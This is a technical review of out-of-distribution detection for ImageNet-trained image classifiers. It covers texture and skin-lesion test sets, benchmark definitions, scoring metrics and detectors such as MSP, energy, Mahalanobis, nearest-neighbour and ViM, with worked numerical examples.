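# Texture, skin and medical-lesion images as out-of-distribution tests for image classifiers trained on everyday photographs

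## What these test images are and why they are used

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. In much of the research on classifiers, the list comes from ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.3 million everyday photographs of animals, objects and scenes in 1,000 classes. When an ImageNet classifier receives a close-up of a mole on a patient's back, it should give no label, because no class covers moles or bare skin, but it has no way to do that. Its last layer computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier always returns the class with the highest probability, so it labels the mole as an animal, a plant or a household object.

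The top probability may be small, which hints to the user that the answer is unreliable, but it may also be large. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, warn of silent failures in medicine, where a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence and no warning in the output.

Researchers call images in-distribution (ID) if they match the kind and classes of images a classifier was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they don't. A detector is an extra rule that scores each image and rejects low-scoring ones as OOD before anyone acts on the classifier's label. Testing a detector requires images it should reject. For ImageNet classifiers, one standard choice is a set of plain textures. Medical images could serve the same purpose, but they are not standard. OpenOOD, a public benchmark for detectors, contains textures but no medical images, so Gutbrod and colleagues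 built a medical counterpart. Most of the evidence on skin and tissue images therefore comes from classifiers trained on medical images, often after initial training on everyday photographs, rather than from ImageNet classifiers.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

Nearly all experiments use labels to decide whether a test image is out-of-distribution (OOD). *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first edition of the benchmark, counts an image as OOD when its label is not among the training classes. CIFAR-10, for example, is a small set of photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. For a classifier trained on it, a picture of an apple is OOD, but a blurred picture of a truck is not.

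Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data in earlier work, so they wrote one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the second edition. Under their definition, data is OOD if almost all of it falls where the training data almost never does. Formally, both datasets are treated as distributions over pairs of an image and its label. The second distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if, for every δ between 0 and 1 and every positive ε, some region of pairs holds more than δ of the second distribution's probability and less than ε of the training distribution's. For example, a car image labelled "car" is OOD for an animal classifier because such a pair has probability zero under the animal data.

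The label rule and the formal definition give different answers when only the appearance of an image changes. A semantic shift is a change in what an image shows, such as an animal species the classifier never learned. A covariate shift is a change in how the image looks, for instance because of a different camera or lighting, and it may leave the label unchanged. The formal definition, read strictly, would make a charcoal sketch of a dog OOD for a classifier trained only on photographs, since sketches have almost no probability under the training data. Zhang and colleagues still count such images as ID because the correct label is still "dog". Their full-spectrum detection adds blurred, restyled and re-collected ImageNet images to the ID test data, so a detector scores lower if it rejects a blurry dog.

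Gutbrod and colleagues object to this practice for hospital use. Medical training data is often scarce, and a classifier may well fail on images from an unfamiliar scanner, in which case a detector that flags them is useful. They separately measure whether a detector can tell covariate-shifted images from ordinary ones. Which practice is better seems to depend on whether the classifier still labels the shifted images correctly, which varies by application.

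### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Yang and colleagues divided their test sets into near-OOD sets, which differ from the training data only by a semantic shift, and far-OOD sets, which also have an obvious covariate shift. For CIFAR-10, the near group consisted of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which are also small photographs of objects, and the far group included handwritten digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet-1K, the near group consisted of four photographic collections from which they had removed images of ImageNet classes, and the far group included textures, handwritten digits and street-view house numbers.

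The second edition changed how it grouped the test sets for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues argued that with 1,000 varied classes, it is hard to tell from the labels alone which new classes are near and which are far, so they grouped the sets by how well detectors did on each. The near group holds SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that its makers selected by hand. The far group holds textures, along with iNaturalist (photographs of plants, in the version that ImageNet tests use) and OpenImage-O (a varied sample of web photographs), which were both outside the far group in 2022. The second edition also dropped the digits and house numbers from the ImageNet test.

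Both editions label textures far-OOD, but for different reasons. The 2022 edition based the label on the images themselves, while the 2023 edition, for ImageNet, based it on how well detectors had performed on them, so the finding that detectors do better on far-OOD than on near-OOD images is partly a result of how the label was defined. A magnified mole is plainly far-OOD for an ImageNet classifier under the 2022 rule, but under the 2023 rule one would have to run the detectors before labeling it.

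Both terms also depend on the classifier. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021), far-OOD means pictures from outside dermatology or pictures of poor quality, and near-OOD means skin conditions absent from training. For such a classifier, an ordinary mole may well be ID. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses three categories of OOD images for classifiers of chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides: unrelated images, badly prepared images, and images of conditions the classifier had not learned.

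The scheme is also hard to apply to medical images. A CT scan and an MRI scan of the same patient's brain have the same diagnosis, so on a strict reading the CT scan counts as covariate shift, even though a classifier trained on MRI scans can hardly be expected to classify it correctly. Gutbrod and colleagues moved such cases to near-OOD when the difference was large enough to expect unreliable predictions.

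### The texture images

The Describable Textures Dataset (DTD, which many benchmark papers call Textures) predates its use in out-of-distribution testing. Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2013) built it in *Describing Textures in the Wild* to train programs to describe surfaces in ordinary words. They started with 98 English texture words from an earlier psychological study. They dropped words for surface shape ("corrugated") and words with no definite visual counterpart ("messy"), and merged near-synonyms such as "coiled" and "spiraled". That left 47 words with 120 images each, or 5,640 images in total.

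The researchers searched Google and Flickr for the texture words and related terms, and downloaded about 100,000 results. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk removed pictures that had low resolution, had watermarks, or were not almost entirely filled by a texture. Three annotators then voted on whether each remaining picture matched its word, and the researchers checked a shortlist of about 200 per word by hand.

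No one sorted the images in this procedure by the object that carried the texture. That suited the purpose, since "veined" fits a leaf as well as a slab of marble. The paper itself opens with the examples of a striped shirt, the veined wings of a butterfly and the scaly skin of an animal. The 47 words include "freckled" and "wrinkled", which can both describe human skin, so DTD can contain skin although none of its categories is called "skin".

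Huang and Li (2021) brought DTD into ImageNet testing in *MOS*. They wanted a test at that scale because the usual baseline detector wrongly accepted about 17% of OOD images when the classifier had 50 classes and about 77% when it had 1,000. They used all of DTD but filtered their other three test sets, which came from iNaturalist and two scene databases, keeping 110 plant classes and 50 categories from each scene database that were missing from ImageNet-1K. They wrote that they had made sure no concepts overlapped with ImageNet-1K, but for DTD that assurance can rest only on its category names, which are adjectives.

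### The skin-lesion images

Doctors take dermoscopic images through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light that they hold close to or against the skin. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification* (Mohseni, Yap and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical magnification of 10 to 15 times, with polarized light that reveals structures a few millimetres below the surface. The images show mostly texture: pigment networks, dots, globules and streaks. The lesion is bright and large, and the background hardly varies. For a classifier trained on whole objects in their surroundings, such an image has much in common with a DTD image.

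HAM10000, short for "Human Against Machine with 10000 training images", is one of the standard collections of skin-lesion images. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, gathered its 10,015 images from a university clinic in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, where doctors had taken them over 20 years. The team scanned some from photographic slides and extracted the Australian images from 122 PowerPoint files. The set covers seven diagnostic categories of pigmented lesion very unevenly, with 6,705 images of common moles (melanocytic nevi), 1,113 of melanoma and 115 of dermatofibroma, a benign growth. Pathologists had confirmed the diagnosis in 53.3% of the images. The other diagnoses rest on follow-up visits, agreement between two experts or a microscope examination of the living skin.

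The source collections for HAM10000 mixed dermoscopic images with ordinary close-ups and wider views of the body. To separate them, the team retrained an ImageNet network on 1,501 images that they had labelled by type, and it sorted held-out images with 98.68% accuracy. This suggests that a network can easily learn to recognise dermoscopic images when trained to do so, but it doesn't show that an ImageNet classifier can recognise them without that retraining. In a final manual review, the team also removed images with clothing, jewellery or tattoos, because these might identify a patient. As a result, HAM10000 contains very little that could pass for an ImageNet object, whereas nobody had ensured this for DTD.

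The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs a public archive of such images and a series of competitions. HAM10000 was the training set for the 2018 diagnosis task. Its 10,015 images show only 7,470 different lesions, according to ISIC's *Challenge 2018* listing, so many are repeat photographs. For 2019, ISIC released a larger training set of 25,331 images and credited HAM10000, BCN20000 and a set abbreviated MSK as its sources. *BCN20000* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2019) describes 19,424 images from a Barcelona hospital. They include harder cases than those in HAM10000, such as lesions on nails and mucous membranes, lesions too large for the device, and lesions with little pigment. The training part of BCN20000 has 12,413 images, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*. If the 2019 training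 set includes all of these and all of HAM10000, about 2,900 of its images came from MSK.

| Set | Images | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (also the ISIC 2018 diagnosis training set) | 10,015 | 7 diagnoses |
| BCN20000, complete | 19,424 | includes lesions in hard-to-diagnose places |
| ISIC 2019 training set (includes HAM10000) | 25,331 | 8 diagnoses |
| ISIC 2019 test set | 8,238 | the same 8, plus "none of the others" |

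The last entry in the table, ISIC (2019), is itself an OOD test. Competitors had to recognise an outlier class that had no training examples, and ISIC has kept the test images' labels private.

HAM10000 is part of ISIC 2019, and papers sometimes mix up the names of the ISIC datasets. *Predictive and discriminative localization of pathology using high resolution class activation maps* gives the size of the whole ISIC archive as 25,331 images, which is actually the size of the ISIC 2019 training set. *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Based Approach for the Classification* reports 33,569 images for ISIC 2019 and 11,526 for HAM10000. The first figure is the sum of the 2019 training and test sets. The second is one image short of the sum of HAM10000 and the 1,512 test images from 2018, so both figures probably combine training and test data. *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of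 AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (2026) uses both datasets and describes the overlap correctly. The overlap matters because a classifier trained on ISIC 2019 and tested on HAM10000 is being tested on images from its own training data.

### Tissue slides, endoscopy and tests in the other direction

Histology images show thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope, and endoscopy images come from a camera inside the body. PathMNIST, a histology set with nine tissue types, has 89,996 training and 7,180 test images. Gutbrod and colleagues built three benchmarks for classifiers trained on medical tasks. One uses small squares cut around single cells in 503 slide images of tumours. Another uses video frames from gallbladder operations, in which the classifier had to name the surgical instrument. The third uses brain scans.

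Everyday photographs sometimes serve as the OOD images for classifiers trained on medical images. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps* (2025) tests a skin-lesion classifier and a tissue-slide classifier on chest X-rays, head scans and iSUN, a set of natural images. *Out of distribution detection for skin and malaria images* (2021) tests a skin-lesion classifier on images that include 3,000 ImageNet pictures and photographs of healthy skin. In *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025), skin and tissue pictures are themselves the far-OOD images for a classifier of other medical images, and the detector separates them perfectly. Gutbrod and colleagues doubt that pictures of things like cats are much use for judging a medical system, and perfect scores on far-OOD images do suggest that some of these tests are too easy to rank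 detectors.

### Why researchers choose them, and what each reason assumes

These images are used mainly because their labels seem to show that they contain none of the classifier's classes. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) uses all 5,640 DTD images and describes them as disjoint from the object categories that the classifiers know. This assumes that a category's name tells you what is in the picture. However, a photograph labelled "striped" may show a striped animal that has its own ImageNet class, and a classifier that names the animal is then right. Including such images in an OOD test set is called contamination, and it makes a detector look worse than it is because each one it accepts counts as an error. Later inspection of DTD did find objects from the training classes. The assumption looks much safer for dermoscopic images. Skin does appear in the training photographs, since "person"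 is one of ImageNet's eight top-level groups, but a magnified mole would not be a correct example of any class.

Test images are also chosen for their appearance. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests classifiers of plant disease, includes DTD because textures differ in structure from training images that centre on an object. A texture has no outline or background, and the same pattern runs from edge to edge. This choice assumes that what looks very different to a person will also look different to a network, which the tests are supposed to check. But when content and appearance change together, a detector can score well by reacting to appearance alone. Yang and colleagues report the complaint that early benchmarks rewarded detectors for picking up superficial differences between datasets, and Zhang and colleagues dropped two older test sets because visible processing artefacts made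 detection trivial.

These image sets are used partly because they are easy to obtain. DTD is a public benchmark, and anyone can download HAM10000 and ISIC 2019 for non-commercial use under a Creative Commons licence. But they may not be representative of the images a classifier receives in use. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* points out that dermatoscopes are rare outside dermatology clinics, so a general-purpose classifier is much more likely to receive a phone picture of a mole than a dermoscopic one. The phone picture may include clothing, a hand or furniture, which may make it more like the training photographs than the test images are.

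Finally, a mistake on these images is easy to recognise. A skin lesion clearly belongs to none of ImageNet's classes, whereas people can disagree about whether an unusual breed of dog belongs to one of its dog classes. A detector that accepts a skin lesion as a normal ImageNet photograph has therefore made a clear error, provided the image contains no object from the training classes. Correct rejections are much weaker evidence that a detector works well. A detector that rejects every texture can recognise gross differences from its training images, but it may still accept an unfamiliar animal or, in a clinic, an unfamiliar disease.

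### How a detector is scored

In the notation of Huang and Li, a detector computes a score S(x) for an image x and accepts the image as ID if S(x) is at least γ, the threshold. Otherwise it rejects the image. The oldest common choice of score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the classifier's top label. With $f_i(x)$ for the logit of class i and C classes,

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

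Suppose a toy classifier with three classes outputs logits of 5, 2 and 1 for an image. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and the first makes up 94% of their sum, so the MSP is 0.94. The image would be accepted at a threshold of 0.9 and rejected at 0.95.

MSP is a logit-based detector, which means it works from the network's class outputs. Other logit-based detectors use the largest logit without softmax, or combine all the logits into a single quantity called the energy. Feature-based detectors use an image's features, the long list of numbers the network computes before the logits, and check whether they lie close to those of the training images. Some measure the distance to the centre of the nearest class, and others the distance to the nearest individual training images. ViM is a hybrid that combines the logits with the part of an image's features that falls outside the main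 directions of the training features.

Researchers compare detectors mostly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen ID image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen OOD image. Suppose three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD images score 0.7 and 0.4. The ID image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 83%. Random scoring gives 50% on average. An AUROC below 50% means the detector tends to score OOD images as more normal than ID images.

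AUROC covers all thresholds, but a system in use needs a single one. FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. The five images above are too few to set a 95% threshold, but a threshold of 0.6 accepts all three ID images. It also accepts the OOD image that scored 0.7 and rejects the one that scored 0.4, so the false positive rate is 50%.

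The false positive rate can depend on which images a paper calls positive. Yang and colleagues treat ID images as the positives, while Zhang and colleagues switch to OOD images. The switch leaves AUROC unchanged if the score is also reversed. In the example, catching the OOD images requires a threshold above 0.7, which also rejects the ID image scoring 0.6 and makes the false positive rate one in three. Gutbrod and colleagues call OOD images positive but still set the threshold by the ID images, so a reader cannot tell from the label "FPR95" alone which error was counted.

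## Theory: why an unfamiliar image can receive a confident label

In the toy example of the last section, logits of 5, 2 and 1 gave a top probability of 0.94. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the same result, as do logits of 0, −3 and −4, because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. An image that matches every class badly, but one of them less badly than the rest, can therefore get the same top probability as an image that matches one class well.

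Doubling the logits from 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 raises the top probability from 0.936 to 0.997. The classes keep their order, and the change adds no information about the image. Multiplying all the logits by any factor greater than 1 raises the confidence in the same way.

Training does not correct this, because every training photograph has a correct label on the list. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that label. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has some of the features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with high confidence, although it looks like neither animal.

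Adding a class for "none of these" seems to work only when the training examples for that class resemble the unfamiliar images that turn up later. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, to tell keyboards from porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but not hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines than with cups. Similarly, an extra class trained on images of brickwork and fabric might not cover skin moles.

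### The argument about inputs far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for a large family of networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), confidence tends to 1 in almost every direction away from the data. A ReLU outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.

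The proof starts from the fact that such a network is piecewise linear. For a given pattern of on and off units, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so the logits are a linear function of the pixels plus a constant, f(x) = Vx + a. This also holds for networks with convolutions, skip connections and pooling. A different pattern gives a different V and a. Since the number of patterns is finite, the network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one such function in each.

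Next, take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that the points αx trace out a ray. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line can't leave one and come back to it later. With finitely many regions to pass through, the ray must end up in one that it never leaves. From then on the logit of class k is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

where $v_k$ is the k-th row of V. As α grows, each logit follows a straight line with slope $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. Unless two rows of V are identical, which hardly ever happens in a trained network, almost every x gives one class k* a steeper slope than all the others. The probability of that class is

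$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{\alpha \langle v_l - v_{k^*},\, x\rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

Every slope difference in the exponents is negative, so each term of the sum shrinks to zero as α grows and the probability tends to 1, whatever the input shows. With two classes, slopes of 0.3 and 0.2, and equal constants, the probability is 0.73 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 100.

Rescaling the logits before softmax, a common way to reduce a network's overconfidence, doesn't change the limit, but changing the architecture can. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on the distance between the input and the stored training points. Far from all of those points, the logits approach zero and each of K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. The networks in common use don't lose confidence in this way.

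Pixel values in a photograph of skin, as in any image, have a fixed range, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, so they can't grow without limit. Hein and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images for this reason. To test whether the technique still works within this range, they multiplied images of random noise, each by the smallest α that brought the confidence to 99.9%. The median α was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10. They then moved the pixel values back into the permitted range. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still got more than 95% confidence, depending on which of four small datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) the network was trained on.

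These findings have limited scope. If the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, multiplying by 8.1 and cutting off at 1 sets about 88% of the values to 1, the maximum, so many of these images were probably almost entirely white. They don't resemble fabric or moles. The same networks were overconfident, but not certain, on real photographs from other datasets. The CIFAR-10 network's top probability averaged 0.80 on house numbers and 0.95 on its own test images. None of the four networks was an ImageNet classifier. The theorem as stated also excludes vision transformers, a newer type of network, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

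Hein and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem through training. They added noise images to the training data, searched near each one for the variant that the network classified with the highest confidence, and trained the network to give every class equal probability on those variants. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed about the same. Average confidence on house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, but on CIFAR-100, whose pictures resemble the training photographs, it stayed at 0.76. Training on noise seems to help with images that are plainly unlike photographs and to do little for other photographs. They did not test textures, which might belong to either group.

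The theorem shows that a ReLU network has no built-in tendency to become unsure as inputs get stranger. It doesn't explain why a particular mole gets a confident label, because a dermoscopic image lies within the same range of pixel values as the training photographs. The explanation has to come from what the network computes from the image.

### What the layers keep

A unit in an early layer of a convolutional network receives its input from a small patch of the image, which contains little besides colours, edges and fine repeating patterns. Later layers combine these signals over larger areas. Training adjusts all the layers to raise the logit of the correct class above the others, and does nothing to make the last layers preserve differences that don't help with this. Whether a picture shows living skin through a magnifier doesn't distinguish any ImageNet class from another. A network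 may well detect the unusual colours of a mole in its early layers and lose most of that information before the logits.

The classifier's confidence can fall or rise. The late layers may respond weakly because the mole has no legs, wheels or leaves. Or they may respond strongly to the few features it shares with some class, perhaps a dark round shape on a paler background, in which case the missing legs do not lower that class's score.

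*Mysteries of the Deep* measured this progression in a 12-layer version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. For each layer, the study counted how often its units matched words for colours, textures, objects and so on. Matches for colours and textures peaked in layers 2 to 5, and those for objects and activities in layers 9 to 12. The pattern was much the same on eight datasets. CLIP learned from captions rather than from a fixed list of classes, so this is indirect evidence about ImageNet classifiers. A network trained only to choose among 1,000 labels would probably lose more class-irrelevant detail, but the study did not measure that.

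In most of the seven types of network that *Mysteries of the Deep* tested with ImageNet as the ID data, early layers were poor at detecting texture images, even if they register texture best. The final layer was usually the best single layer. The method may partly explain this, because the study fed early features into the network's final projection or classification step, which had not been trained on them. In the ordinary classifiers, the early layers gave almost equal probabilities to all classes. Combining a few well-chosen layers worked better. In one CLIP model, it cut the average share of wrongly accepted OOD images from 42% to 31%, with the biggest drop on textures, though the share rose on one set of scenes. The combination changed little for transformers trained as ordinary classifiers, so the result is of limited use for the classifiers this report covers.

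### Reliance on texture, and on scattered pixels

A DTD image shows a surface and no object, so it matters how much a classifier relies on texture. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose it only about 22% of the time. They then trained the same architecture on a version of ImageNet with repainted surfaces, where texture no longer predicted the label, and the share of shape answers rose to about 81%.

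Much of the reliance on texture therefore comes from the training data rather than the architecture, and the 22% figure applies to only one generation of networks. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported about 87% shape answers on the same kind of test for a very large transformer trained on far more data, so the 2019 figure should not be applied to such models. However, the test measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict. A close-up of cracked mud has no competing shape, so even a network that prefers shapes can use only the surface.

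Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found a more extreme case in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They removed pixels from an image step by step, each time choosing those that mattered least to the classifier's confidence, and stopped before the confidence dropped below a set level. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 remained confident with 95% of the pixels masked, although people could recognise nothing in what was left. The researchers then checked whether this confidence was only an odd reaction to masked images, which are themselves unfamiliar inputs. They trained new classifiers on the remaining pixels alone, and these did nearly as well on held-out images prepared in the same way, so the pixels do carry information about the label. A skin or texture image could contain a similar scatter of pixels by chance, although the study didn't test such images.

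### Energy

The detectors in common use each try to recover some information that the top softmax probability throws away. The energy score restores the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, in its simplest form, as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{f_i(x)}$$

and use −E(x) as the detector score, so that higher means more normal. For logits of 4, 1 and 0 the exponentials add up to about 58.3, so the score is log 58.3, or about 4.07. For 0, −3 and −4 it is 0.07, although the MSP is 0.94 in both cases. The two scores are related by

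$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = E(x) + \max_i f_i(x)$$

The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) equals the energy plus the largest logit. Ordinary photographs tend to have a lower energy and a higher top logit than OOD images, so adding the two cancels part of the difference that a detector needs. In an example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

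Liu and colleagues describe the energy score as theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs, meaning that common kinds of image should score higher than rare ones. The training loss does not guarantee this, because adding the same constant to every logit of an image shifts its energy score by that constant but leaves its softmax probabilities and loss unchanged. Still, researchers observe that trained networks tend to give ordinary photographs higher scores, which makes the score useful. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, using the energy score lowered the average share of wrongly accepted images across six OOD sets from 51% to 33%, though the improvement was smallest for textures.

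An energy-based detector should reject a texture or lesion image that activates no class strongly, because all its logits will be low. It will accept an image whose pattern drives a single logit high, as stripes might do for "zebra". The ReLU argument also applies to the energy score, which grows without limit far out along a ray whenever the winning class's logit has a positive slope.

### Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours

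To measure how far an image's features lie from the nearest class, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all the classes, that records how features vary around their class averages. With φ(x) for the features of an image, the score is

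$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(\varphi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\varphi(x)-\mu_c)$$

This score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. The distance measures each deviation from that average relative to the usual spread in that direction. Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. A deviation of 2 in the first adds 1 to the squared distance, while a deviation of 0.5 in the second adds 25.

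A texture is thus easy to reject if it differs even slightly from a class's training images in features that hardly vary among them, but hard to reject if it differs only in features that already vary widely. Colour may be one such widely varying feature in the case of dermoscopic images, since the training photographs show objects in all kinds of light.

The score is well founded if the features of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Lee and colleagues motivate this assumption by showing that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to exactly the probabilities of a softmax classifier. But a softmax classifier can also have features with quite different distributions, and the paper claims only that they might be Gaussian. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) applied a standard statistical test of the assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*,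 and the features of every class failed it. With thousands of images per class, even a slight departure from a Gaussian can fail such a test, so the result does not show how much harm the assumption does.

Lee and colleagues also computed the score at different depths of a network trained on CIFAR-10, and early layers often performed better than the last one. This seems to contradict the poor performance of early layers in *Mysteries of the Deep*. The results probably differ because Lee and colleagues estimated new averages and a new covariance for each layer, rather than passing its features through a final step built for something else. If so, early layers contain information that would expose an odd texture, but a detector has to be fitted to those layers to use it.

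Sun and colleagues dropped the assumption about shape altogether. Their detector scales every feature vector to length 1, finds the k-th nearest training image, and uses the negative of that distance as the score:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad z(x) = \frac{\varphi(x)}{\lVert \varphi(x) \rVert_2}$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the scaled feature vector of the k-th nearest training image. Sun and colleagues set k to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. They found that distances between a standard classifier's unscaled features did not work well. After scaling, distances depend on the relative strengths of the features, not their overall strength. On one ImageNet network, trained so that images of the same class cluster tightly, the method's rate of wrongly accepting OOD images was about 25 percentage points lower than a Mahalanobis detector's.

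A texture image can be far from every class average but close to its nearest neighbours in the training set. If a few hundred of the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs were close-ups of fur, woven cloth or tree bark that fill the frame, they would barely move any class average, so a similar texture could still be far from every average. But with k set to 200, those few hundred close-ups would be enough to give it near neighbours. The nearest-neighbour method should therefore reject a texture most easily when it resembles nothing in the training set, including close-ups. Dermoscopic images probably meet this condition for an ImageNet classifier, but probably not for a classifier trained on lesions.

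### The residual score and ViM

The step from features to logits also discards information. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, start from the last layer, which computes the logits as l = Wᵀx + b, where x now stands for the feature vector rather than the image. If there are more features than classes, some changes to x have no effect on any logit. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so at least 1,048 dimensions are invisible to MSP, to energy and to every other score that uses only the logits. A texture could differ from all the training images in those dimensions and still produce the logits of an ordinary photograph. (Some transformers have fewer features than classes, in which case this part of the argument lapses.)

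Wang and colleagues shift the features so that b drops out, and then find the D directions along which the training features are largest overall. These span what the paper calls the principal space, P. The residual score is the length of whatever part of x lies outside it:

$$\text{Residual}(x) = \lVert x^{P^{\perp}} \rVert$$

A high residual suggests that an image is OOD, whereas the earlier scores are low for OOD images. The residual should be large for a texture that activates features in combinations that photographs of objects rarely produce. But it doesn't depend on the classes, so it can't detect an OOD image that shows something new through the usual combinations. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why scores that don't use class information did well on DTD but less well on the plants of iNaturalist, which differ from ImageNet's classes in fine detail.

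ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, treats the residual as the logit of an extra class, a kind of "none of these" that needs no training examples:

$$\text{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \lVert x^{P^{\perp}} \rVert}}{\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{l_i} + e^{\alpha \lVert x^{P^{\perp}} \rVert}}$$

The constant α (unrelated to the one in the ReLU argument) scales the extra logit so that its average over the training images equals that of the top ordinary logit. With the earlier logits of 4, 1 and 0, ViM is 0.26 if the extra logit is 3 and 0.87 if it is 6, while the MSP is 0.94 in both cases. Sorting images by ViM is equivalent to sorting them by the scaled residual plus the energy, so an image that scores as normal on one of the two can still be rejected if the other is large enough.

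Dermoscopic images look much more alike than everyday photographs do, so their features probably sit close together. If that cluster lies away from the training features, any of these detectors will reject almost all of the lesion images. If it lies in a dense region of the training features, a detector may accept almost all of them or even score them as more normal than the ID images, as has happened with some medical sets. A result on HAM10000 may therefore depend on the position of a single cluster, and using a different network could reverse it.

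### Can a detector learn from ordinary images alone?

Every detector above uses only ID data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether that can be enough. They used PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets close to the lowest possible error for every distribution in a stated family. They proved that no such algorithm exists for several broad families. One obstacle is overlap between ID and OOD images. If the two can look the same, the best decision depends on how common each kind is, and ID training data contains no information about that. The paper also gives conditions under which detection is learnable in some practical settings.

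This obstacle may apply to moles even though pictures of them hardly overlap with ImageNet photographs. Detectors work on features, and Li and colleagues argue that features can overlap even when the pictures do not. In a small demonstration, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Nothing in training had required the network to separate dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis detector got an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

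For ImageNet classifiers, Li and colleagues built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both ID and OOD images. A real detector would not have the OOD images to train on. They tested the oracle with four networks and three OOD sets, including DTD. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong because a curved boundary through the same features might do better than a linear one. They also found that keeping only the most useful feature directions for a given OOD set raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the directions that helped most with a set of object classes the networks had not been trained on made detection worse on DTD and iNaturalist. So the features often contain the necessary information, but someone who has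 only ID data cannot know which part of them to use.

A one-dimensional example from the paper shows why a better model of the training data may not improve OOD detection. The ID data follow a bell curve centred on 0, and the OOD data follow one centred on 2. An exact model of the ID data scores −2 and 2 as equally unusual. The best detector would flag only high values, but building it requires knowing on which side the OOD data lie. Li and colleagues found something similar in the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance in the Mahalanobis score with one that weights all directions equally, the model fitted the training data worse but detected OOD images better.

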